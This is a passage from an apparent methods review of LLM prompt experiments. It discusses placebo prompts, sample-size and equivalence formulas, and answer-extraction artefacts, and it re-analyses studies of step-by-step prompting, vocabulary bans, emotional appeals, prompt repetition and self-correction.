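Using more placebos doesn't help if they all share a flaw. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), which concerns researchers' output rather than prompts, responds to a critique that used six placebo rules. Each rule labelled some authors as pretend AI users, and their output rose about as much as that of real users. But all six rules favoured productive authors, so the share of real users in the placebo groups was 1.3 to 1.5 times what it should have been, and the placebos therefore contained part of the treatment. Likewise, 19 prompt placebos that all tell the model to take care would make the real instruction look useless.

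### Repeat runs and the number of questions

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise.

Pairing problems and averaging over answers can still make much smaller differences detectable. For HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two models with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 11 points to reach p = 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The reduction could be larger or smaller when comparing two prompts instead of two models.

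Under greedy decoding, repeat runs differ only because of rounding and hardware. Averaging over a model's possible answers requires random sampling, and the experiment then measures average accuracy under sampling. This is often more useful than accuracy under greedy decoding, but the report should state which was measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single sampled output per prompt mixes the prompt's effect with random variation between samples, and so can make prompts look more influential than they are. If money is limited, running ten placebos once each makes more sense than running one placebo ten times, because it averages over differences in wording as well as sampling variation.

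No number of repeats makes up for too few questions. The number required for a paired comparison follows from a standard formula, which Kotawala recommends for model evaluations:

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here d is the share of questions that change between right and wrong, and δ is the true difference in accuracy. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a threshold of p = 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the invented experiment, 80 of 500 questions changed between the placebo and the instruction, so d is 0.16. Detecting a content effect of 2.4 points would take about 2,170 questions. With 500, the researcher had an 80% chance of detecting the content effect only if it was at least about 5 points, which is larger than the entire gain the instruction seemed to produce.

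d can be estimated from a small pilot run, but δ should be the smallest effect worth knowing about, not the effect the pilot showed. Online calculators can lead to a sample that is too small. Kotawala tried five common tools and formulas on one example that needed 1,028 paired questions. With three of them, a user who applied the usual textbook correction for pairing would get 515.

### Showing that a content effect is small

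To show that an instruction is no better than a placebo, a researcher has to show that the difference between them lies within a stated margin. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough experiment will never produce a significant one.

The standard method for testing equivalence is called two one-sided tests. Before the run, the researcher sets a margin within which a difference is too small to matter, such as 2 points in either direction. The instruction and the placebo count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies inside the margin. In the invented experiment, this interval runs from −0.5 to 5.3 points, so the result is inconclusive. The researcher can't claim a difference because the interval includes zero, and can't claim equivalence because it extends well past 2.

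Comparisons are often inconclusive. Singh's collection includes 1,398 comparisons between older models and their compressed versions. In 69% of them, the data neither showed a difference nor established that the two were within 2 points of each other. Singh also examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had a numerical margin declared in advance.

Singh's formula for the number of questions is

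$$N = \frac{(1.64 + 0.84)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

where m is the margin. With d at 0.16 and a margin of 2 points, it gives about 2,470 questions, and a margin of 1 point would take four times as many. This assumes that the true difference is exactly zero, and any real difference pushes the number up. The difficulty of the questions doesn't enter the formula except through d. In Singh's data, the hard science questions of GPQA typically needed 749 questions for a 2-point margin, while the easier MMLU needed 2,164, because compression changed more of the answers on MMLU.

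A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports paired tests that found a difference between the languages for four models, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, well within the declared margin of 10. A 10-point margin would make a claim of equivalence worthless for a prompt instruction that might gain 3 points.

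Choosing the margin after seeing the data is a subtler form of cheating, because some margin will always be wide enough for the result to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) avoids this by reporting the smallest margin each of its results would satisfy only as a limit on how large the effect could be. One replication could exclude only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper calls that result inconclusive rather than null.

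A planned positive control makes a null result more convincing. Yang and colleagues' question about whether the patient was male served as one. A prompt experiment could include an instruction that is certain to help, such as one that supplies a formula the problems require. If the experiment doesn't detect that improvement, a null result for "check your reasoning" is very weak evidence that the instruction has no effect.

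### Checking that the answers can be read

All of these calculations start from a count of right and wrong answers, and that count depends on whether the scoring program can find the answer. *LLMs on Drugs* (Doudkin, 2025) gave GPT-5-mini 100 science questions from ARC-Challenge under each of five prefixes. One was a sober control, and the other four told the model it was under the influence of alcohol, cocaine, LSD or cannabis. Every prompt asked for a final line with the letter of the answer, but the software stopped each response at 300 tokens. A response without a letter counted as wrong.

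Accuracy fell from 45% in the control to 10% with the alcohol prefix, which would be a spectacular effect of one sentence on reasoning. But the number of responses without a readable answer rose from 21 to 60. The last column is calculated from Doudkin's counts:

| Prefix | Correct, out of 100 | No readable answer | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober control | 45 | 21 | 57% |
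| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

Doudkin attributes the drops largely to the broken answer format, and reports that the model often began reasoning correctly but never gave a letter. This explanation fits the cocaine results fairly well, since excluding unreadable responses narrows the gap with the control from 24 points to 10. For alcohol, the gap narrows only from 35 points to 32, so missing letters can't fully explain that drop.

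The last column is also an unreliable measure of reasoning, because the responses that reached a letter may have been the ones to easier questions, and the mix of questions probably differs between prefixes. If all the missing answers under alcohol had been right and all those in the control wrong, alcohol would have scored 70 and the control 45. In the opposite case, alcohol would have scored 10 and the control 66. The counts alone therefore don't settle which prompt led to better reasoning. The control's accuracy of 57% among readable answers is also very low for this model on school science questions, so the length limit or the extraction rule may have spoiled some of those answers as well.

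Even with a placebo, the measured content effect will include a format effect if the instruction makes responses longer or clearer than the placebo does. Researchers should therefore count unreadable and cut-off responses separately in every condition during a pilot run, while they can still raise the length limit or fix the extraction rule.

In the main run, unreadable answers should count as wrong in the headline score, because dropping them would leave each prompt with a different set of questions. People or a separate model should then assign a second score by reading the full responses without knowing which prompt produced them. If the content effect appears in the first score but not the second, the instruction changed how the model presented its answers without improving its reasoning, though that change may still be useful to someone who runs the software.

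## Which reasoning instructions beat a placebo

"Let's think step by step" is probably the best-known reasoning instruction, and it passed a placebo test in the paper that made it famous. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. Nine phrases encouraged reasoning, four discouraged or misdirected it, and three had nothing to do with it. The model was text-davinci-002, a now obsolete version of GPT-3, with greedy decoding. These are some of the results:

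| Phrase | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | Encourages reasoning (best of nine) | 78.7% |
| "First," | Encourages reasoning | 77.3% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | Encourages reasoning (worst of nine) | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | Misleading (best of four) | 18.8% |
| None | Bare condition | 17.7% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
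| "Abrakadabra!" | Irrelevant | 15.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | Irrelevant | 13.1% |

The total effect of the step-by-step instruction is 61.0 points. The irrelevant phrases average 15.4%, so the added-text effect is −2.3 points and the content effect is 63.3. The content effect is between 61 and 66 points with any of the three placebos, so the choice of placebo hardly matters. Picking the best of nine phrases slightly inflates the measured effect, but even the worst of the nine scored 28 points above the best irrelevant phrase.

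The phrase in the second row, "First,", did almost as well as the full instruction, even though it contains no advice. Kojima and colleagues put each phrase at the start of the model's answer, so the model continued from it as if it had written the phrase itself. After "First,", the natural continuation is the first step of a solution. The full instruction may have worked the same way, because it resembles the openings of worked solutions in the training data. Wang and colleagues' "duck duck goose" experiment suggests this for a later model. The placebos rule out the idea that any phrase would work, but they don't show whether the model was following advice or continuing a familiar opening.

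A placebo result on one benchmark also may not hold on others. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the instruction seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. To get a final answer, Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with a short phrase for the model to complete. When they changed that phrase to "The answer is", accuracy without the instruction rose to 54.3% and accuracy with it fell to 52.3%. The 42-point gain was therefore almost certainly a format effect. On MultiArith, the same change raised accuracy without the instruction only from 17.7% to 22.7%, while accuracy with the instruction was 79.3%.

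### An earlier test with the opposite result

Kojima and colleagues took their categories of phrase from Webson and Pavlick's *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), which reported nearly the opposite result. Webson and Pavlick used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the sentences. An instructive template contained a question about whether the first sentence justified the second, an irrelevant one put a remark about overboiling bonito flakes between them, and a null template added no text.

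Webson and Pavlick gave the models between 4 and 256 labelled examples in each template and measured how fast accuracy improved. The models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, and far more slowly with null templates, which add no text, so adding text had a large effect but its content had almost none.

The two studies are compatible because instructions could help in different ways in each. Webson and Pavlick's models only chose between "yes" and "no", so an instruction couldn't help by getting them to write out their reasoning. The labelled examples also taught the task, so a description of it could add little. Without examples, most of the models did barely better than guessing, whichever template was used. The exceptions were the T0 models, which had been trained on hundreds of written prompts. The T0 model trained on the most datasets responded differently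 to every category of template.

The meaning of a template also had some effect when the models had examples to learn from. Every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two kinds of misleading template. With an irrelevant remark, the models could still learn the task from the examples, but a question such as "is this a sports news?" could point them to the wrong task.

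### What "step by step" adds to newer models

Several studies of newer models have found gains much smaller than 61 points. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times per condition. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation or thinking. Among models without built-in reasoning, the gain ranged from a statistically insignificant 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3.

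Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, found the same division on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In eight models run without built-in reasoning, a step-by-step phrase scored 4.4 points above a prompt that asked only for the answer's letter. The other four techniques, which were more elaborate and included asking for a plan or for similar worked problems, gained 3.9 to 4.7 points. In four models that already reasoned, none of the five techniques changed accuracy by more than about half a point. Switching on GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning added 12.7 points.

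The differences among the five techniques are too small to rank them, and a different scoring rule could easily have reversed the order. The highest-scoring technique has the model write and answer its own practice problems before the actual question. Preet and colleagues counted the last answer in each response. Counting the first one instead changed that technique's accuracy by more than 30 points.

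The most negative result comes from *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025), which tested six techniques and found almost no significant differences. Its preprint, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), gives figures for five of the techniques on 750 hand-checked questions. The average gain was zero for "Let's think step by step" and one point for telling the model it was an expert. But the questions covered several kinds of reasoning, and *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, an analysis of more than 100 papers, found that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic.

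None of these studies included a placebo. Preet and colleagues came closest with a technique that repeated the prompt without asking for reasoning. In the models without built-in reasoning, this technique scored 1.2 points below the ordinary prompt, so extra length alone probably doesn't explain the four-point gains.

#### Bare conditions that already contain reasoning

Writing out the reasoning may still help even when the instruction to do it yields only a small gain, because the model may write out its reasoning with or without the instruction. In Vaugrante and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it.

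In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared "Let's think step by step" with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they also wrote the start of the model's answer and stopped the model after 16 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.

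Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its built-in reasoning off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the reasoning instruction raised its score by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced answers. The gains differ because the model wrote a longer answer than requested on 79% of the problems. The researchers checked a sample of 80 such answers from its mathematics tests, and every one contained a reasoning step. Across 29 smaller models, long requested answers to the same problems were right 38.0% of the time, much closer to the 46.9% with the instruction than to the 17.7% for forced answers. Some of these smaller models still gained a great deal over their requested answers. On GSM8K, the third of them with the largest gains improved by an average of 69 points.

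When Ariel and colleagues stopped asking models to leave out their working, nearly every answer on GSM8K was long. For these models, a study that compares "think step by step" with "give only the answer" therefore mostly measures the harm done by the second instruction. Comparing an ordinary prompt with and without "think step by step" would show whether the phrase is worth adding, and on a current model it would probably help little.

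The forced answer is a useful control for the effect of written reasoning, but it isn't a placebo for the instruction because it changes what the model can write. Ariel and colleagues also note that starting a model's reply and cutting it short can alter its answers in other ways. A placebo for the instruction would put an irrelevant phrase in the same position and leave the model equally free to write at length. Kojima and colleagues tested this in 2022, but these later studies did not.

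### E-Prime and the ban on filler words

A study by Rodney Jehu-Appiah found that asking models to write in E-Prime, which is English without any form of the verb "to be", changed their reasoning. Jehu-Appiah proposed that losing the verb forces a model to spell out relationships it could otherwise gloss over with "is". *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) added active controls, which the earlier study lacked.

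The new experiment put 130 questions to six models under five conditions, four times each, for 15,600 planned trials. Every prompt began by asking the model to think step by step. The rest of the prompt varied:

| Condition | Further instruction | Accuracy | Trials counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Write clear, natural English and be accurate and thorough | 83.0% | 2,740 |
| E-Prime | Avoid every form of "to be" | 86.7% | 1,469 |
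| Metacognitive prompt | Check assumptions, verify the logic and four similar suggestions | 87.2% | 2,649 |
| No-Have | Avoid every form of "to have" | 88.4% | 2,601 |
| Filler-word ban | Avoid 20 words such as "very", "really" and "just" | 89.7% | 2,460 |

The filler-word ban is an active control rather than a content-free placebo, because it gives the model a task in every sentence and offers style advice by suggesting more precise replacements for the banned words. Jehu-Appiah was testing the removal of a verb that matters for reasoning, which the ban does not involve. Jehu-Appiah predicted that the ban would score about the same as the control, but it had the highest score, and E-Prime had the lowest of the four treatments.

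That is strong evidence against the original theory, as Jehu-Appiah accepts. If banning "very" helps at least as much as banning "is", the benefit of E-Prime probably doesn't come from removing "is". We can draw this conclusion without a content-free placebo.

Jehu-Appiah's new explanation is that language models have fluent but shallow habits, and that any constraint on their wording improves reasoning by disrupting those habits. On this account, a trivial ban works best because the model has to check constantly for the banned words but rarely has to rebuild a sentence. Jehu-Appiah came up with this explanation after seeing the data and describes it as a hypothesis.

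#### Unequal exclusions

The number of trials differs greatly between conditions. The software required a rewrite whenever an E-Prime answer contained a form of "to be". This happened in 45.6% of the E-Prime trials, which the main analysis excludes. No other condition had rewrites. Only 70 E-Prime trials on syllogisms remain, compared with 402 in the control.

Leaving out the rewritten answers probably doesn't invalidate the results. Adding them back, using the accuracies that Jehu-Appiah reports for each model, lowers E-Prime's accuracy from 86.7% to about 86.3%. The mix of tasks doesn't explain the results either. If all seven kinds of task count equally, the filler-word ban still leads the control by 6.2 points and E-Prime by 3.4.

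Answers that the scoring program couldn't read are a bigger problem for the metacognitive prompt. Jehu-Appiah excluded them instead of counting them as wrong, and they made up 7.8% of trials with that prompt and 5.4% of control trials. Counting them as wrong would cut the metacognitive prompt's lead from 4.2 points to about 1.9. The filler-word ban's lead, measured across all trials including those that broke the ban, would stay close to 6 points.

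The gains also came mostly from three of the six models. With the filler-word ban, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24 points higher than with the control, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 15 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 11 points higher. For the other three models, the difference ranged from −1.3 to +3.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is especially doubtful because the analysis included only 182 of its 520 planned control trials and 243 of its 520 planned filler-ban trials. GPT-4o-mini did worse with each of the three word bans than with the control, although the paper claims that all six models did better under constraints.

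#### Repeated questions

Each condition could produce up to 24 answers per question, and those answers aren't independent, so Jehu-Appiah reran the overall comparison with a method that groups answers by question. All four treatments still beat the control. The evidence was much stronger for the filler-word ban (p < 0.001) than for E-Prime (p = 0.010). The ban raised accuracy on 68 questions and lowered it on 24, so its overall gain can't be due to a few odd questions.

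The order of the four treatments is less certain, and the new explanation depends on it. Jehu-Appiah writes that they rank in "perfect inverse order of theoretical depth". But by the paper's own ordering, the metacognitive prompt is shallower than the ban on "to have", so it should have scored higher, and it scored 1.2 points lower. The grouped analysis compares each treatment only with the control, so it can't show which treatment is best.

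#### No unrelated text

The filler-word ban adds about 150 tokens to the prompt, far more than the control's two short sentences. No condition added 150 tokens of unrelated text, so some of the 6.7-point gain could come from adding any text of that length. This is plausible because random strings of letters raised one Gemini model's accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although those strings were much longer.

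The control prompt asks for "clear, natural English", which could encourage the fluent habits that Jehu-Appiah blames for mistakes. If so, the four treatments may have done better partly because they lacked this request.

A useful extra condition would list the same 20 words in a passage of the same length, say that they are common in English, and ask the model to do nothing about them. If accuracy rose as much as it did under the filler-word ban, then watching for banned words couldn't be the cause. The present data count against the explanation that constraints help by making the model write more, because answers under the ban were shorter than the control's on all seven kinds of task.

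### Dictionary entries for a French model

The dictionary test in *Right Tool, Right Job* included unrelated text. Relevant French–English word pairs produced a gain of 2.33 points, which did not beat the 2.60-point gain from unrelated pairs.

The results for the three separate tasks reveal how little the model could do in any condition:

| Task | No word pairs | Relevant pairs | Unrelated pairs | English words paired with themselves |
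|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| MNLI (a similar task with three possible answers) | 32.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.0% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the first two tasks and 33% on the third. The word pairs therefore raised the model's scores from slightly below chance to about chance, and they changed nothing on RTE. The whole difference between relevant and unrelated pairs comes from BoolQ.

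A 125-million-parameter model that can barely attempt the questions is a poor test of whether a glossary can help, so the result is very weak evidence about larger models that know both languages.

### Emotional appeals

EmotionPrompt adds lines such as "This is very important to my career" to a prompt. Its inventors reported a relative improvement of 115%, but Vaugrante and colleagues found in the original paper's results that this figure depended on picking the best of 11 emotional phrases. Averaged over all 11, the improvement was 4.4% on the same group of tasks and 2.6% over all the benchmarks. In Vaugrante and colleagues' own test, emotional phrases raised accuracy by one point, which was not significant.

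*Sticks and Stones* (Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports a much larger test, with 28,000 trials on five models from that year. Of these trials, 12,000 used positive framings, 12,000 used negative ones and 4,000 used neutral prompts. Some researchers expect praise to lower accuracy by making models eager to please, and others expect threats to lower it through something like stress. Positive and negative framings differed by 0.04 points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.42.

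An interval that narrow is evidence that praise and threats affect accuracy almost equally. It doesn't show that emotional text has no effect, because each framing served as an active control for the other. Both framings scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral prompts' 88.9%, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Joshi and colleagues later tested a distracting text without emotional content, and they report that the result supports distraction as the explanation for the small loss. This is the right kind of placebo, but they chose it after seeing the main result and label it exploratory. It also matters less here than it would for a technique that worked, since there was no gain to explain.

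### Repeating the whole prompt

The best recent candidate for a technique that beats a placebo is to include the whole prompt twice, which adds no advice. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) did this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They reason that in most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so when the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without any information from the question. In the second copy, every token can draw on the entire prompt.

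Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and asked them not to reason. Repeating the prompt did significantly better than giving it once in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The threshold was a lenient p < 0.1, but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce about three or four wins and as many losses. Fourteen of the 70 comparisons used two tasks designed to show the technique at its best. On one of these, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

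The placebo was a row of full stops that made the prompt as long as the repeated version, and it didn't improve accuracy. It wasn't quite content-free, because it included a line telling the model to ignore the full stops and answer the question above. A long row of punctuation could also be unusually distracting, but that wouldn't explain the repeated prompt's wins, because they were over the original prompt.

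Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it. This is more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, since an explanation based on token order predicts the difference and one based on length alone does not.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the question won five comparisons, lost one and tied 22. They point out that step-by-step answers often begin by restating the question, which would make a second copy of it redundant.

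Other researchers have had less success. In *ReasonLab*, repetition did slightly worse than the ordinary prompt in models without built-in reasoning and made no clear difference in the others. In their preprint, Vaugrante and colleagues tested a similar technique called re-reading, which helped two Llama 3 models significantly but none of the other four models. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor harmed. These studies used different models, tasks and numbers of copies, any of which could explain the disagreement. Only Leviathan and colleagues included a length-matched placebo.

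### Results by technique

Of the two techniques that beat a placebo, one worked by leading the model to write out a solution and the other by giving it a second copy of the question. Neither result is evidence that telling a model to be careful helps. The closest prompt to "check your reasoning carefully" in these experiments is Jehu-Appiah's metacognitive prompt, which no one has tested against an unrelated text of the same length.

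In the table, "not tested" means that these studies compared the technique only with a bare or neutral prompt, a request for a direct answer, or another instruction.

| Technique | Control used | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step", 2022 model | Three irrelevant phrases | 78.7%, against 13.1% to 17.5% | Beat the placebo on one model and one task |
| "Think step by step", newer models | Ordinary prompt, or requested or forced direct answer | From a loss in some models to an average gain of 69 points in others, depending on the task and the control | Not tested |
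| Task description, with labelled examples | Irrelevant sentences and no added text | Models learned equally fast with irrelevant sentences | Did not beat the placebo |
| E-Prime | Neutral prompt and filler-word ban | 86.7%, against 83.0% and 89.7% | Original theory failed; not tested against unrelated text |
| Filler-word ban | Neutral prompt | 89.7%, against 83.0% | Not tested |
| Metacognitive prompt | Neutral prompt | 87.2%, against 83.0% | Not tested |
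| Asking for a plan or similar worked problems | Request for the answer's letter | Gain of 4.6 to 4.7 points without built-in reasoning, none with it | Not tested |
| Expert role | Unmodified question | Gain of 1 point, not significant | Not tested; no clear gain |
| French–English word pairs | Unrelated pairs | Gain of 2.33 points, against 2.60 | Did not beat the placebo, in a model close to guessing |
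| Emotional appeals | Neutral prompt; distracting text added later | 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral | No gain to explain |
| Repeating the whole prompt | Full stops of equal length | 47 wins and no losses in 70 comparisons; no gain from full stops | Beat the placebo without reasoning; later results are mixed |

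## What self-correction gains contain

Instead of putting "check your reasoning carefully" in the original question, a user can wait for the answer and then ask the model to check it. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer without any outside information about whether it is right. A repair is a wrong answer that becomes right, damage is a right answer that becomes wrong, and the net change in accuracy is the difference between the two. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages, then

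$$\text{net change} = (1 - A)\,r - A\,d$$

An accurate model has more correct answers to damage than wrong answers to repair. If 80% of its first answers are correct, the share of wrong answers it repairs must be four times the share of correct answers it damages for accuracy to stay the same.

A request to review an answer adds text, gives the model another attempt, and gives the scoring program another chance to find an answer. It may also hint that the first answer was wrong. A placebo turn would control for most of these effects. It is a second message of about the same length that asks for the final answer in the same format but not for a review, such as "Thank you. Please put your final answer on a separate line."

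### What a content-free second turn could do

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right. A second message then makes it change 10% of its answers, each to one of the other three options at random. About 80 right answers become wrong. About 20 wrong answers also change, and a third of these, about 7, become right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 72.7%, even though the message contained nothing that could mislead the model.

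With K options, and a share q of answers changing, the general formula is

$$\text{net change} = \frac{q\,(1 - KA)}{K - 1}$$

This is negative whenever the model does better than guessing. If the answer is a number, a random change almost never produces the right one, so accuracy falls by about qA.

Now suppose the researcher uses the answer key to send back only the 200 wrong answers, and the model has to change every one. Guessing among the remaining three options corrects about 67 of them and can't change any right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 86.7%. With only two options, it would rise to 100%. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) makes the same point about a baseline that tells small models that their answer was wrong and has them answer again. In a yes-or-no task, that message practically reveals the correct answer.

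Random changes can therefore look like harm or like improvement, depending on which answers the researcher sends back. But this calculation assumes that changes are spread evenly over questions and options, and real changes aren't. A model is most likely to change its answer where two options were nearly tied, and if its first choice was wrong, the runner-up is often right. Suppose the second message again changes 100 answers, but only on questions where the right option and one wrong option were nearly tied. If the model first picked each about half the time, about 50 answers go from wrong to right, about 50 go from right to wrong, and accuracy stays at about 80%.

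| Effect of the second turn on 1,000 answers | Repairs | Damage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers change to a random option | 7 | 80 | 72.7% |
| 100 nearly tied answers change to the runner-up | 50 | 50 | 80.0% |
| All 200 wrong answers, and no others, change to a random option | 67 | 0 | 86.7% |

The objection is right, so researchers can't calculate the effect of a placebo turn from the number of answers that changed. They have to run one. Testing several wordings would be better, because even a polite request to repeat the answer may suggest that something was wrong with it.

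### Answer keys, weak first prompts and extra attempts

The best-known criticism of self-correction, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), identified three flaws in earlier studies that had reported large gains. The models tested in the paper are now obsolete, but the flaws can affect a study of any model.

One flaw was using the answer key to decide when to stop. The model didn't review answers that were already right, so it couldn't change them to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with this method. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after up to two rounds of self-correction.

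Guessing could explain most of that gain. If the model had switched to a random option every time it was sent back, accuracy would have reached about 82% after one round and between 86% and 88% after the second, depending on whether the model avoided both of its earlier answers or only the latest. GPT-3.5 did switch often. When Huang and colleagues stopped using the answer key, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, so it must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers. GPT-4 switched less readily. With the answer key, its accuracy rose only from 82.0% to 85.5%, less than forced guessing would have achieved.

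Guessing doesn't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% there with the answer key, but it had up to three attempts, and Huang and colleagues ran it at temperature 1, so each attempt could differ. In a separate experiment with another version of GPT-3.5, a single answer scored 76.7% and a majority vote over three fresh answers scored 82.5%. Three fresh answers checked against the key would score at least as high as the vote, because a majority can't be right unless at least one answer is. Resampling alone might therefore account for the whole gain.

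Without the answer key, reviewing lowered accuracy or left it the same on every benchmark. These are the results after one and two rounds:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
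| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. This may well be true, but the losses in accuracy alone don't show it. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 would have lost as much accuracy in the first round by switching 54% of its answers at random. The review prompt included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Without a placebo turn, we can't tell how much of the loss came from that suggestion, from the failed review, and from having to answer again.

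The GSM8K results support the objection about near-ties. GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its answers over two rounds. If it had changed answers regardless of whether they were right, and replaced them with random numbers, accuracy would have fallen by about 19 points, but it fell by 1.2. Many of the changes must have corrected wrong answers or replaced one wrong answer with another. Solving the problems again from scratch at temperature 1 could have produced much the same pattern without any checking.

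The wording of the review request also matters. After one round of review, Llama 2 scored 43.5% on GSM8K when told that the answer might be correct or incorrect, and 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. The two requests are both fairly neutral, yet the scores differ by 14.5 points, though Huang and colleagues used only 200 questions. Neither request can serve as a placebo for the other because both ask for a review.

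A weak first prompt was another flaw. In one earlier study, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the requirement to use all of them was clear only in the feedback prompt. Self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%. The instruction helped, but it didn't need a second turn. When Huang and colleagues put it into the first prompt, a single attempt covered 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

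The third problem was unequal numbers of attempts. Multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers, had looked impressive compared with a single answer. On GSM8K, a debate that used six responses scored 83.2%, but a majority vote over six independent answers scored 85.3%. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. The models therefore seem to have done worse when they saw each other's answers.

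Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned these complaints into criteria in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work up to May 2024. They call a study unrealistic if it relies on the correct answers, and unfair if the first answer was weaker than it could have been with the same information. By these standards, they found no earlier study that showed successful self-correction through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or large-scale training in self-correction.

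To show that a model can correct itself unaided, Kamoi and colleagues require an improvement over its best first answers. They require a comparison with a strong alternative, such as a majority vote, only for the claim that self-correction is better than other methods. The first requirement leaves a gap, because an improvement over the first answers is a total effect that can come from a second attempt or a more readable answer as easily as from a successful review.

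### Splitting a gain into changed answers and readable answers

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) measured how much of the change in accuracy after a review comes from readability. They had models answer with greedy decoding, then asked them to review their reasoning, fix any errors and otherwise keep the answer, for up to two rounds. The main study has 29 cells, each a combination of one model, one benchmark and one wording of the review request. The models were four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-12B.

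The scoring program counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so accuracy can change in three ways:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The gain from self-correction is exactly the sum of three parts, each measured as a share of the full set of questions. The content part is repairs minus damage on questions where the program could read both answers. The recovered part counts questions where the first answer was unreadable and the second was right. The lost part, which is negative, counts questions where the first answer was right and the second was unreadable. A question with two unreadable answers counts as wrong both times, so it doesn't affect the gain.

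"Content" here refers to the model's answer, not to the content effect of an instruction. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Total | Content | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
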